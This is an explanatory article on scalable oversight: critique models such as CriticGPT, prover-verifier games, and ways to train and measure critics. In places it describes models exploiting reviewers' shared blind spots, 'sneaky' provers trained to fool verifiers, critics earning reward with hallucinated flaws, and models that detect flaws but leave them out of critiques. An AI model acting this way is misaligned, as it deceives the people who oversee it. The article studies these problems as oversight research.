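# Making AI answers easier for people to check with critique models and prover-verifier games

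## Why AI answers are laborious to check, and two ways to help

Critique models and prover-verifier games are two methods for making AI answers easier for people to check. A critique model, or critic, reads an answer and writes comments on its possible flaws for the reviewer, the person who has to judge it. A prover-verifier game trains the answering model itself to write solutions whose correctness a weaker model can assess. Both methods belong to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on helping people supervise AI work that is too hard for them to judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI ran the founding experiments with human reviewers between 2022 and 2024, using language models far weaker than later ones.

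Even a short computer program can be hard to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) uses a task from an earlier study of security in AI-assisted programming, which is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but allows no access to files outside the directory "/safedir". OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reproduces ChatGPT's answer. The code converts the path to its full form, then tests whether the resulting text starts with "/safedir". It is tidy and has a comment above each step, but the test is wrong. The path "/safedir_other/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the function opens a file that it should refuse.

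To find this flaw, a reviewer has to know that the test compares characters without checking where a directory's name ends, and then think of a directory name that would wrongly pass. Confirming the flaw takes seconds once somebody has pointed it out. CriticGPT, the critic in the experiment, described the test as insecure because users could get round it with similarly named directories or with symlinks (entries that redirect to a file somewhere else). It recommended a different function, commonpath, which compares whole directory names. A reviewer still has to check this comment before relying on it, because commonpath fixes only part of the problem. It deals with the similar names but does not follow symlinks, so a link inside "/safedir" that leads elsewhere would still get through.

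### What depends on the reviewer

AI companies train their models on human judgements of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare and rate several answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because training requires far more ratings than people could supply. Finally, they train the answering model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF works because judging an answer is usually faster than writing an ideal one, but it also carries reviewers' blind spots into training. If reviewers approve the file-access function, the model is rewarded for writing code like it.

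*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) observes that reviewers' occasional carelessness is only noise, which stops mattering once there is enough data. Mistakes that reviewers share are worse, because a model can learn to exploit them. The likely result, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), is outputs that look good to people but contain errors they systematically fail to notice. The problem remains with better models, since their remaining mistakes tend to be subtler.

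McAleese and colleagues found a fair number of such errors in ChatGPT's own training data, in answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". They ran a critic over these answers and, where it reported a problem, asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Help from the critique doesn't explain the whole difference, because the first group contained only answers the critic had flagged, while the second group apparently wasn't selected this way.

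Review matters just as much after training, when people have to decide whether to use a model's output. The best data on this comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are accepted. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

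The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. Automated AI review made up much of the difference, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

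The study is good evidence that human attention ran short, but only weak evidence about whether the code got worse as a result. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals only reflect defects that somebody notices soon, and the study covered a single company that was unusually keen on AI and had unlimited budgets for it.

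Reviewers can also no longer judge work by how well it is written. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic referees long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. That did little harm when writing well took effort. Now that AI can produce competent prose on demand, neither length nor polish distinguishes good work from bad. This is an argument about peer review, not a measurement, but the neatly commented file-access function fits it well enough.

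### The assumption behind both methods

Both methods assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one, since help would be little use if people had to redo a model's work to judge it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this hypothesis as common to many approaches to scalable oversight. Critique models also require that flaws be easier to verify than to find. Saunders and colleagues give the example of bugs in code.

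Problems in the class called NP have a similar asymmetry. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one might take impractically long. In the problem 3-SAT, for instance, the solver must choose true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, but a checker can reject a wrong answer by pointing to one condition it violates. Saunders and colleagues liken the reviewer to a checker with limited computing time and the model to a solver without that limit. If this comparison holds, people could supervise work that they could not have done themselves.

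Real tasks aren't guaranteed to be easier to check than to do. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Checking a hash may be no easier than computing it, since the obvious check is to compute it again. But finding the data from its hash is much harder than confirming a proposed match.

Their more troubling example is climate policy. Suppose a model proposes a carbon tax, and a critic objects that the tax would cost more than the warming it prevents. To confirm the objection, the reviewer has to settle a complex economic question that depends on a forecast of what climate change will do. These difficulties also made the original proposal hard to judge, so the reviewer has no easy way to confirm even a sound objection.

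### A helper for the reviewer, or a different answer

A critique model comments on an answer without changing it. CriticGPT, trained largely on code with known bugs, takes a question and an answer and returns a set of comments, each attached to a quoted passage. The reviewer then has more to read and must decide which comments to accept. Because a critique model needs only the finished text, it can work on answers from any source. Saunders and colleagues used theirs on summaries written by models and by people, including some that people had written to mislead.

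A prover-verifier game changes how the answer is written. Kirchner and colleagues trained one model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and rewarded it for convincing a smaller model, the verifier. They trained the verifier in turn to resist deception. The reviewer gets a single text with no commentary. The game aims directly at checkability, which has two parts. Completeness means that the prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect solutions, even those that a prover of the same kind has written to fool it.

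Checkability is how well one model can assess another's solutions, while legibility is how accurately and quickly a person can judge whether a solution is right by reading it. Training for checkability could have failed to improve legibility, since a small model might find a solution easy to assess because of a pattern that means nothing to a person. Kirchner and colleagues compare legibility to a court's written opinion, which has to let others spot an error in the decision. A legible solution can do that without recording how the model arrived at it.

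The choice between the two methods depends partly on practical constraints. A firm that buys its AI model from someone else can add a critic immediately, but it cannot train the model with a prover-verifier game, because it does not control the model's training. The game also requires training problems with known answers and may make the model somewhat less accurate. Its advantage is that readers do not need a second system to help them check each answer.

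### What the burden consists of

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on using weak models to criticise stronger ones, describes both methods as "lowering the cognitive burden of evaluation". The phrase comes from the paper's survey of earlier work and is not one of its results. "Burden" can also mean several things, and an experiment may find that one of them falls while another does not change.

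The simplest measure of checking effort is minutes per answer. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code, though most of the snippets were short. Judging a summary is quicker. In an early trial by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers without help spent 6.27 minutes on each answer and found 0.74 flaws. With eight model-written critiques, they spent 6.26 minutes and found 1.31 flaws.

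The critiques in that trial did not reduce total reviewing time, but the time per flaw found fell from about eight and a half minutes to under five. Reviewers shown four critiques fell in between, finding 1.06 flaws in 5.82 minutes. However, the flaw count includes trivial complaints as well as serious ones, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some of the flaws their assisted reviewers reported were fairly unimportant.

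Measuring accuracy under a time limit avoids this. The experimenter gives people a short time to judge each of a set of answers whose correctness is already known, and records how often they judge correctly. Accepting a bad answer lowers the score, and so does rejecting a good answer because of an imaginary flaw. Kirchner and colleagues use this as their test of legibility, but note that it is only one of many possible tests.

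Checking an answer can also require expertise. The people who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues reported a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals, but they still sometimes lacked knowledge that a task required, for example of a particular software library. If help allows a generalist to do as well as a specialist, it reduces the burden of checking, which matters to anyone hiring reviewers, even if every review takes as long as before.

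The remaining component is felt effort, which experimenters can learn about only by asking people. It is probably the closest to what "cognitive burden" means in ordinary speech. The main results of the three OpenAI papers that Jin and colleagues cite for the description concern flaws found, the rated quality of critiques, and accuracy when time is short. People might catch more flaws with a critic's help but find the work more tiring, since they have to weigh two texts against each other. The experiments with human reviewers test Jin and colleagues' description, which may hold for some components and not others.

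### Answers a person can follow and answers only a computer can check

A computer can easily check some answers that no person could read through. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof after running it through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

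No prover-verifier game between language models offers a guarantee of that strength. But the proof was too long for a person to read. At forty lines to the page, it would fill about 425,000 pages. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist, said no human yet fully understood it. Alpöge did not follow all of its arguments either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and researchers began turning the code into shorter explanations that specialists could read.

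The computer could do nearly all of the checking because mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely in Lean. Few questions that people ask AI systems come with a specification like that. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair summary or a sensible climate policy, so a person has to read the answer and judge it. The file-access function is only a partial exception. A computer can try the path "/safedir_other" instantly, but somebody has to think of trying it.

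## Training a model to write critiques

To train a critic, developers need either good critiques for it to imitate or a way to score the critiques it writes. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues had people score a model's critiques, and made the scoring easier by planting known bugs in the code it critiqued. Other groups have since tried to avoid most of the human scoring, for instance by testing whether a critique leads a model to a correct answer. This kind of score is easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure whether the critique would help a person.

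### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues worked mainly on topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises one aspect of a text instead of the whole. Their reviewers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 passages, which came from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles, mostly news. The researchers asked for topics that nobody could cover just by searching for a keyword. They also asked for at least one question per passage about something the passage did not mention, so that the model would learn to leave the summary empty in such cases.

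Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on multiple tasks, which they illustrate with a question about a passage. The passage is a story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does the work himself. The narrator ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a character from a video game. The question asks for a summary of the setting, and the answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. In the table, "question" includes the passage.

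| Task | Input | Output | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Question | An answer | The story is set in a medieval kingdom |
| Critiqueability | Question and answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain flaws? | Yes |
| Critique | Question and answer | A comment on a flaw | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Helpfulness | Question, answer and critique | Yes or no: is the critique valid and helpful? | Yes |
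| Conditional refinement | Question, answer and critique | A new answer that deals with the critique | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |
| Direct refinement | Question and answer | A better answer, written without a critique | (none given) |

The same model learned to write summaries and to criticise them, so the critic has all the knowledge that the summariser has. If the model can recognise Steve when it writes a summary, it should be able to recognise him when it reviews one.

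The researchers collected data in three rounds, because the model had to learn to write summaries before people could critique them. In the first, reviewers wrote questions and summaries, which the researchers used to train the model. In the second, reviewers rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of each, roughly in order of importance. Each critique had to make a single, specific point. Reviewers also graded the severity of each critique as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as serious as the one below.

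Reviewers also often revised the summary after each critique, which produced the examples of refinement. The critiqueability labels required no extra work, because a summary counted as flawed if the reviewer had written a critique of it. Reviewers had to write a critique for any summary they rated below 7.

For the third round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data collected so far and had it write 8 to 16 critiques of each summary. Reviewers marked which were valid and helpful. The final training set for topic-based summarisation contained 15,277 human critiques and 41,724 helpfulness judgements.

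The training was supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the text that a person wrote for the same input. In the critique examples, the critique always follows the word "Yes", meaning that the summary has a flaw. Developers can therefore make the model critique any summary, even a perfect one, by supplying the "Yes" themselves. They then need a way to discard the bad critiques that result.

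The helpfulness task provides one. The model reads a critique and assigns probabilities to the words "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether it is helpful. Its helpfulness score is:

Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

For example, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. In the experiments on assisted review, the critic wrote eight critiques of each summary. The researchers removed duplicates and showed reviewers the rest in order of score. Because the score predicts what reviewers would say, critiques that reviewers tend to accept by mistake will also score highly.

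Reviewers found the trained critic's comments helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in general, but substantially less often than human critiques. InstructGPT did surprisingly well for a model with no training on the task, so a developer should test how well a general model does with a good prompt before collecting thousands of critiques. Imitation is also limited because it teaches the critic to write what reviewers wrote, and reviewers cannot critique flaws they failed to notice.

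### Ratings anchored to planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT from a model in the GPT-4 family using RLHF, so the critic learned from people's ratings of its own critiques. The questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and the researchers selected answers that were at least half Python code. Reviewers then edited most of the answers to insert a subtle bug, a step called tampering.

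In one example, the user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's code correctly creates a new empty list for each position. The reviewer replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which creates one empty list and refers to it n times. The two versions look the same when printed, but in the altered one, an item added to any list appears in all of them. The reviewer then describes the problem as if they had found it while reviewing a colleague's code.

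Before submitting the bug, the reviewer runs an existing critic on the altered code three times. If the critic finds the bug every time, the reviewer is supposed to invent a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated this critic twice during the project, so reviewers had to invent bugs that a stronger critic would sometimes miss.

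The edits might have left a superficial trace that a critic could learn to spot without understanding the code. To test this, the researchers trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no easily detected trace.

The same reviewer next compares four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth is the reviewer's own description of the bug. For each, the reviewer gives a rating from 1 to 7 on whether it:

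- identifies the planted bug
- covers all the clear and severe problems
- contains a nitpick, meaning a real but unimportant complaint
- reports a problem that does not exist
- is concise
- is good overall, compared with the other critiques

The separate questions are needed because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. One critique might correctly describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes two trivial points that are both true. The first is arguably more useful, despite its false claim. Reviewers tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than independent raters did, but they occasionally preferred a model's critique.

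The remaining steps follow ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on the overall ratings, together with as much of ChatGPT's own rating data as they had the resources to process. They then used it to train the critic with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). After training, the reward model can also be used to choose among many candidate critiques of the same answer.

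### What tampering adds

When a bug has been planted in an answer, the rater knows at least one thing that a good critique must contain. Collecting ratings of critiques on unaltered answers would be simpler, but many of those answers have no serious flaw, so much of the raters' effort would teach the critic little. When an answer does have a flaw, raters who don't know about it cannot tell that a critique has missed it. Raters may also be unable to confirm an obscure claim, or may prefer a critique for its style.

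Ratings from different reviewers support this argument. On ordinary low-rated code from ChatGPT's training data, two reviewers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed considerably more often when the code contained a planted bug and came with a description of it. They agreed most often on whether a critique had identified that bug.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered data. These did much worse, both on planted bugs and on natural ones (bugs that ChatGPT had made and a reviewer had caught). The researchers suspect that disagreement among raters produced a poorer reward model. A simpler explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that unaltered code gave the critic fewer serious bugs to learn from. The researchers evaluated these critics with GPT-4 and, because the gap was so large, did not go on to use human raters.

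The disadvantage of tampering is that people plant different bugs from the ones models make. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Part of this difference arose because the researchers only used natural bugs that a reviewer had already noticed. But the mismatch still affected CriticGPT, which learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

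McAleese and colleagues compared the benefit of critique training with that of using a larger model. They trained critics of several sizes and measured how often each missed a planted bug. Extrapolating from the results, they estimated that without critique training, ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT. (Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) They call the estimate naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, which CriticGPT was trained to find.

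On natural bugs, which nobody had planted, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons. The production version of ChatGPT had received far more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers also trained a version with a similar amount of data and compute. CriticGPT found more natural bugs than that version did and made fewer spurious claims, which is better evidence that the critique data itself helped.

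### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct revision

Tampering and rating take a lot of skilled labour, and the data can become outdated when a new model makes different mistakes. On some tasks, a program can do this work instead. Saunders and colleagues had already used programs to critique answers to artificial problems such as adding two six-digit numbers, where a perfect critique names the wrong digit and its correct value. No such program exists for real code, but real code often has tests that show whether it works.

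In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a program's tests to score critiques indirectly, so nobody has to judge the critique itself. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic while keeping the answering model fixed. The answering model writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the answering model revises the program in response. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

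Most critiques from an untrained critic don't lead to a successful revision, so there is little to reward at first. Xie and colleagues therefore start by training the critic to imitate critiques written with more information. They run the original program and give the result to a model as a hint. If the program partly works, for instance, the hint contains the exact error message and the test that failed. The model uses the hint to write a critique, and the researchers train the critic to write the same critique from the code alone.

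In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and each leads to its own revision. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, scores each critique by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two critiques out of eight lead to a working program. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two successful critiques score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes critiques like the successful two more likely and critiques like the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

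Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The answering model, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 7.88% of them on its own and 8.36% when it also served as the critic, without training. The rate was still 8.36% after the imitation stage, because the critic fixed only slightly more programs than it broke. After reinforcement learning, the success rate rose to 11.76% with one revision and 16.24% with five. The same critic raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-4o, from 20.61% to 25.45% after five revisions.

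But on LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems, GPT-4o did better with comments from the untrained critic than from the trained one. CTRL also led the answering model to make larger changes to its programs. Such changes may help programs pass tests, but a critic can earn the reward by proposing a new approach without identifying the bug. A reviewer deciding whether to accept the original program needs to know what is wrong with it.

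*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a further weakness in this kind of reward. The researchers trained critics on school mathematics problems and tracked how well each could tell right answers from wrong ones. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic became too cautious. It rarely spoiled a correct answer, but it left many wrong ones uncorrected. The researchers then tried giving 1 point for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one. This critic repaired more answers, but it also led the answering model to abandon more correct ones.

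With either reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. Critique-RL therefore first rewards the critic only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In a second stage, it rewards the critic for successful revisions. The critic still gets a smaller reward for correct verdicts in this stage, and a penalty for drifting from what it has already learned.

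On MATH, a set of competition problems, a small critic trained in this way gave the correct verdict 82.8% of the time, compared with 69.3% for one trained with CTRL's method. The final answers improved much less, from 46.1% correct to 48.6%. Xi and colleagues did not test the critic with reviewers, but someone who has to accept or reject an answer would probably benefit more from the more reliable verdicts than from the improvement in final answers.

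A successful revision is also weak evidence that the critique helped, since a model may correct its answer simply because it gets another try. Jin and colleagues asked a model to follow detailed instructions and counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of tasks alone and 90.8% when it revised its answers after critiques from a weaker model. It still solved 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. Most of the gain apparently didn't depend on having a good critique.

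Jin and colleagues therefore keep a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. They use these critiques to train the answering model, not the critic. The same filter could help collect examples for a critic to imitate.

### Flaws written by a model

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to do the tampering, which might produce bugs closer to the ones models really make. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried something similar for mathematical reasoning, training two copies of the same model against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step in a solution so that it contains a mistake. The other, a critic, judges whether a step is correct.

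The altered step might happen to be correct. To check this without asking a person, the researchers have another model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accept the flaw only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. When the critic catches an accepted flaw, it gains a point and the generator loses one. When the critic misses the flaw, the reverse happens. The training data also includes correct steps, so the critic can't win by objecting to everything.

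Two rounds of this game raised the critic's accuracy from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors. Training worked better when the generator and critic were evenly matched. The generator was weaker at first, so Chen and colleagues paired an improved generator with the older critic for the second round of data.

The method reduces the need for new human labels but still relies on existing ones, because both models first learned from a dataset in which people had judged individual steps. The test for accepting a flaw excludes any mistake from which a model sometimes recovers, though a reviewer may still want to know about those. The game also doesn't guarantee natural mistakes, because the generator is rewarded for fooling the critic and not for resembling an ordinary model. Chen and colleagues did not test the critic with human reviewers.

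### Checking that the reported flaws exist

Critics trained to give correct verdicts can still give bad reasons for them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem with a critic for mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score of 0 for a fatally flawed proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, or 1 for a complete and rigorous one. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the critic's, the reward is:

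1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it omits a case. A critic that also gives it 0.5, but marks a sound step as wrong, receives the full reward. The reward therefore does not discourage hallucinated flaws as long as the score is right.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the critic's comments and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It assesses whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. The critic's new reward is the old one multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented problem lowers the reward even when the score is correct. The helpfulness task of Saunders and colleagues involved much the same judgement, but here it is used directly to train the critic.

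The average grade of the critic's comments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. However, the grades came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to get high grades from it. Grades from experts would be stronger evidence that the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* also describes how critics can take over labelling from people. At first, the researchers generated several critiques of each new proof and gave them to human experts, who could check the reported problems instead of searching from scratch. Later, the meta-verifier checked the problems instead. A proof received a low score if enough critiques reported problems that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if no critique contained a confirmed problem. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure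 replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure, and they did not measure how much time the critiques saved the experts.

Critiques can be checked more strictly when experts have already listed the errors in a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to compare the critic's list with the experts' list, looking for missed errors and false ones, and uses the result as a reward for training the critic. Once the critic has found the first fatal error, the meta-verifier does not penalise it for complaints about later steps. This comparison makes it harder for a critic to earn credit by inventing a plausible error, but it requires expert annotations for every proof, and a critic could lose credit for finding a real error that the experts missed.

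### Training a critic that people will use

The critic models that Xie, Xi, Chen and their colleagues trained have proved useful only on benchmarks. Those of Saunders and McAleese and their colleagues were tested with reviewers, but Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. Their critic, which OpenAI trained as part of its coding models, can read a project's whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer.

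Trębacz and colleagues argue that a critic for people needs different training from a model that supplies rewards to another model. During training, a false alarm does little harm, and it is worth catching as many mistakes as possible. A person has to spend time on every comment and may stop reading them if too many are wrong. The researchers therefore want comments that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

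Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with an even chance of being right saves 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. If the chance is only one in ten, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the critic should leave the comment out. It might still be worth reporting if the reader were a training program instead of a person.

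In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, a general GPT-5 model given only the changed lines found many important problems but raised many false alarms. The specially trained critic made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. OpenAI's engineers now receive its comments on every pull request, and they change the code in response to 52.7% of the comments. This shows that they find many of the comments worth acting on, but not how many serious bugs they would have missed without the critic. Measuring that would require a comparison with engineers working unaided.

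## What critics miss, invent and leave unsaid

CriticGPT's full critique of the file-access function included the correct comment about directory names and two other objections: the function's error messages could expose internal details, and it opens files only for reading. The user had asked for a function that returns a file and had not mentioned writing to it. McAleese and colleagues published the whole critique and noted that it overstates how serious the other two objections are.

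In another of their examples, which is harder to deal with, a programmer's code encrypts a message but throws away the authentication tag, a short code that lets the recipient check that nobody has altered the message. CriticGPT points this out and also warns that the code imports its encryption library under the wrong name, which could cause a clash with an older, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the critique's comments describes a bug that does not exist, but they don't say which. It is probably the warning about the name, since the code uses the library's usual name. The two comments sound equally expert, and a reviewer would need to know Python's encryption libraries to tell which to believe.

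### Precision and recall

Two standard measures separate these failures. Precision is the share of a critic's comments that are true, and recall is the share of an answer's flaws that the critic reports:

precision = true comments / all comments

recall = flaws reported / all flaws in the answer

In an invented example, an answer has four flaws and a critic makes five comments. Three comments each describe a different real flaw, and the other two are false. The critic's precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%.

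Anyone with enough expertise can estimate a critic's precision by checking its comments one at a time. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real answer. McAleese and colleagues instead measured whether the critique mentioned a bug planted in the code and whether it was comprehensive, meaning that it omitted no clear and severe problem. Comprehensiveness depends on the rater noticing what the critic left out, so a flaw that both miss does not count against the critic.

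Nitpicks are true, so they don't lower precision as defined here, but they still waste a reviewer's time. Saunders and colleagues published a random selection of their model's critiques, which includes an extreme case. The model had summarised why Mike Pompeo, then the US Secretary of State, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The researchers drew eight critiques of the summary and removed the duplicates, which left five. All five were only about the word "principals", which should have been "principles". The model gave the best of them a helpfulness score of 0.73.

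Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught more bugs when they wrote more, but that longer critiques were also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. Probability explains part of this. If each comment independently has a 20% chance of describing the bug that matters and a 30% chance of being false, a critique with two comments has a 36% chance of catching the bug and a 51% chance of containing a false claim. With five comments, the chances rise to 67% and 83%.

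In this invented example, the individual comments in the longer critique are no less reliable than those in the shorter one. But McAleese and colleagues had raters record whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, so a longer critique could do worse on that measure even if its precision stayed the same. In practice, precision may fall too, because a critic that has to keep going will probably run out of good points. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, which suggests that length isn't the only factor and that some models report problems more readily than others.

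### Choosing how much the critic says

McAleese and colleagues wanted to adjust this balance without training a new critic for each setting. Their method, Force Sampling Beam Search, relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which every comment follows a passage quoted from the answer. If a program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it.

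The search works as follows:

1. The program inserts the marker, and the critic writes four different continuations.
2. The reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique, scores all four. The program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of these, inserts the marker again, and has the critic write four continuations of each.
4. It repeats the scoring and extension until there have been four rounds.

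The first round produces four candidates and each later round produces eight, so the total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The program then compares the candidates from every round, including the short early ones, and chooses the one with the highest value of:

reward score + length bonus × number of comments

In a hypothetical example, critique A has a reward score of 1.2 and makes two comments, while critique B has a score of 0.7 and makes five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, A has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2. With a bonus of 0.2, B has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.6. The developer can therefore choose between a short critique and a thorough one by changing the bonus.

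McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. They used the four-comment setting for most of their results. Without the search, CriticGPT's comments were much more precise than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. The same search made ChatGPT more comprehensive, but ChatGPT never reached high precision, so the search did not make up for its lack of critique training.

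On natural bugs, the settings that produce more comprehensive critiques also produce more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which setting is best for reviewers who produce training data. To find out, they would have had to collect assisted ratings at each setting, train a model on each set of ratings and compare the models, which was too expensive. Trębacz and colleagues' calculation of whether a comment is worth showing would settle the matter if the harms it includes were known. But when reviews become training data, the harm from a false alarm includes its effect on a future model, which is difficult to estimate.

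A company with few reviewers could also use the reward model's scores to decide which answers to check. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward scores, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to encounter a hallucinated one. The researchers still describe CriticGPT's overall rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as quite high.

No length setting helps with bugs that the critic cannot find. In a separate experiment on competition programming, McAleese and colleagues had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to get correct and incorrect ones that people would struggle to tell apart. An early critic, which wrote one critique per solution without the search, could not spot the bugs. The researchers suspect that the comparison was uneven, because finding the solutions had taken far more computation than criticising them. They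 did not test whether the critic would have found the bugs with more computation.

A complex bug may also be spread over many lines, so that no single quotation in a critique can show it. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate this case.

### Flaws that a model can detect but does not state

A critic might fail to recognise a flaw, or it might recognise the flaw but fail to describe it. The distinction matters for safety because if a model can recognise that its answer is misleading but its critiques leave this out, a reviewer who relies on those critiques will be misled. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing how well a model generates answers, discriminates good answers from bad ones, and critiques them.

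The researchers put discrimination, critique and generation on the same scale by measuring how well each selects an answer. To test discrimination, they have the model write two answers to a question and estimate the probability that each contains a flaw, then keep the answer with the lower probability. To test critique, they have the model critique each answer. A person judges whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism. For generation, they take an answer without selecting.

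One way of scoring the result is the win rate, which is how often people prefer the selected answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. Generation scores 50%, since it compares like with like. Even perfect selection from two answers cannot exceed 75%. To see why, take one of the two answers as the ordinary one. Half the time it is already the better answer, so perfect selection returns the same answer and the result is a tie, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time, selection finds a better answer and wins:

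½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

With N answers to choose from, the win rate can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two answers. A 60% win rate with two answers is therefore better than it sounds, because it achieves two-fifths of the possible improvement over 50%.

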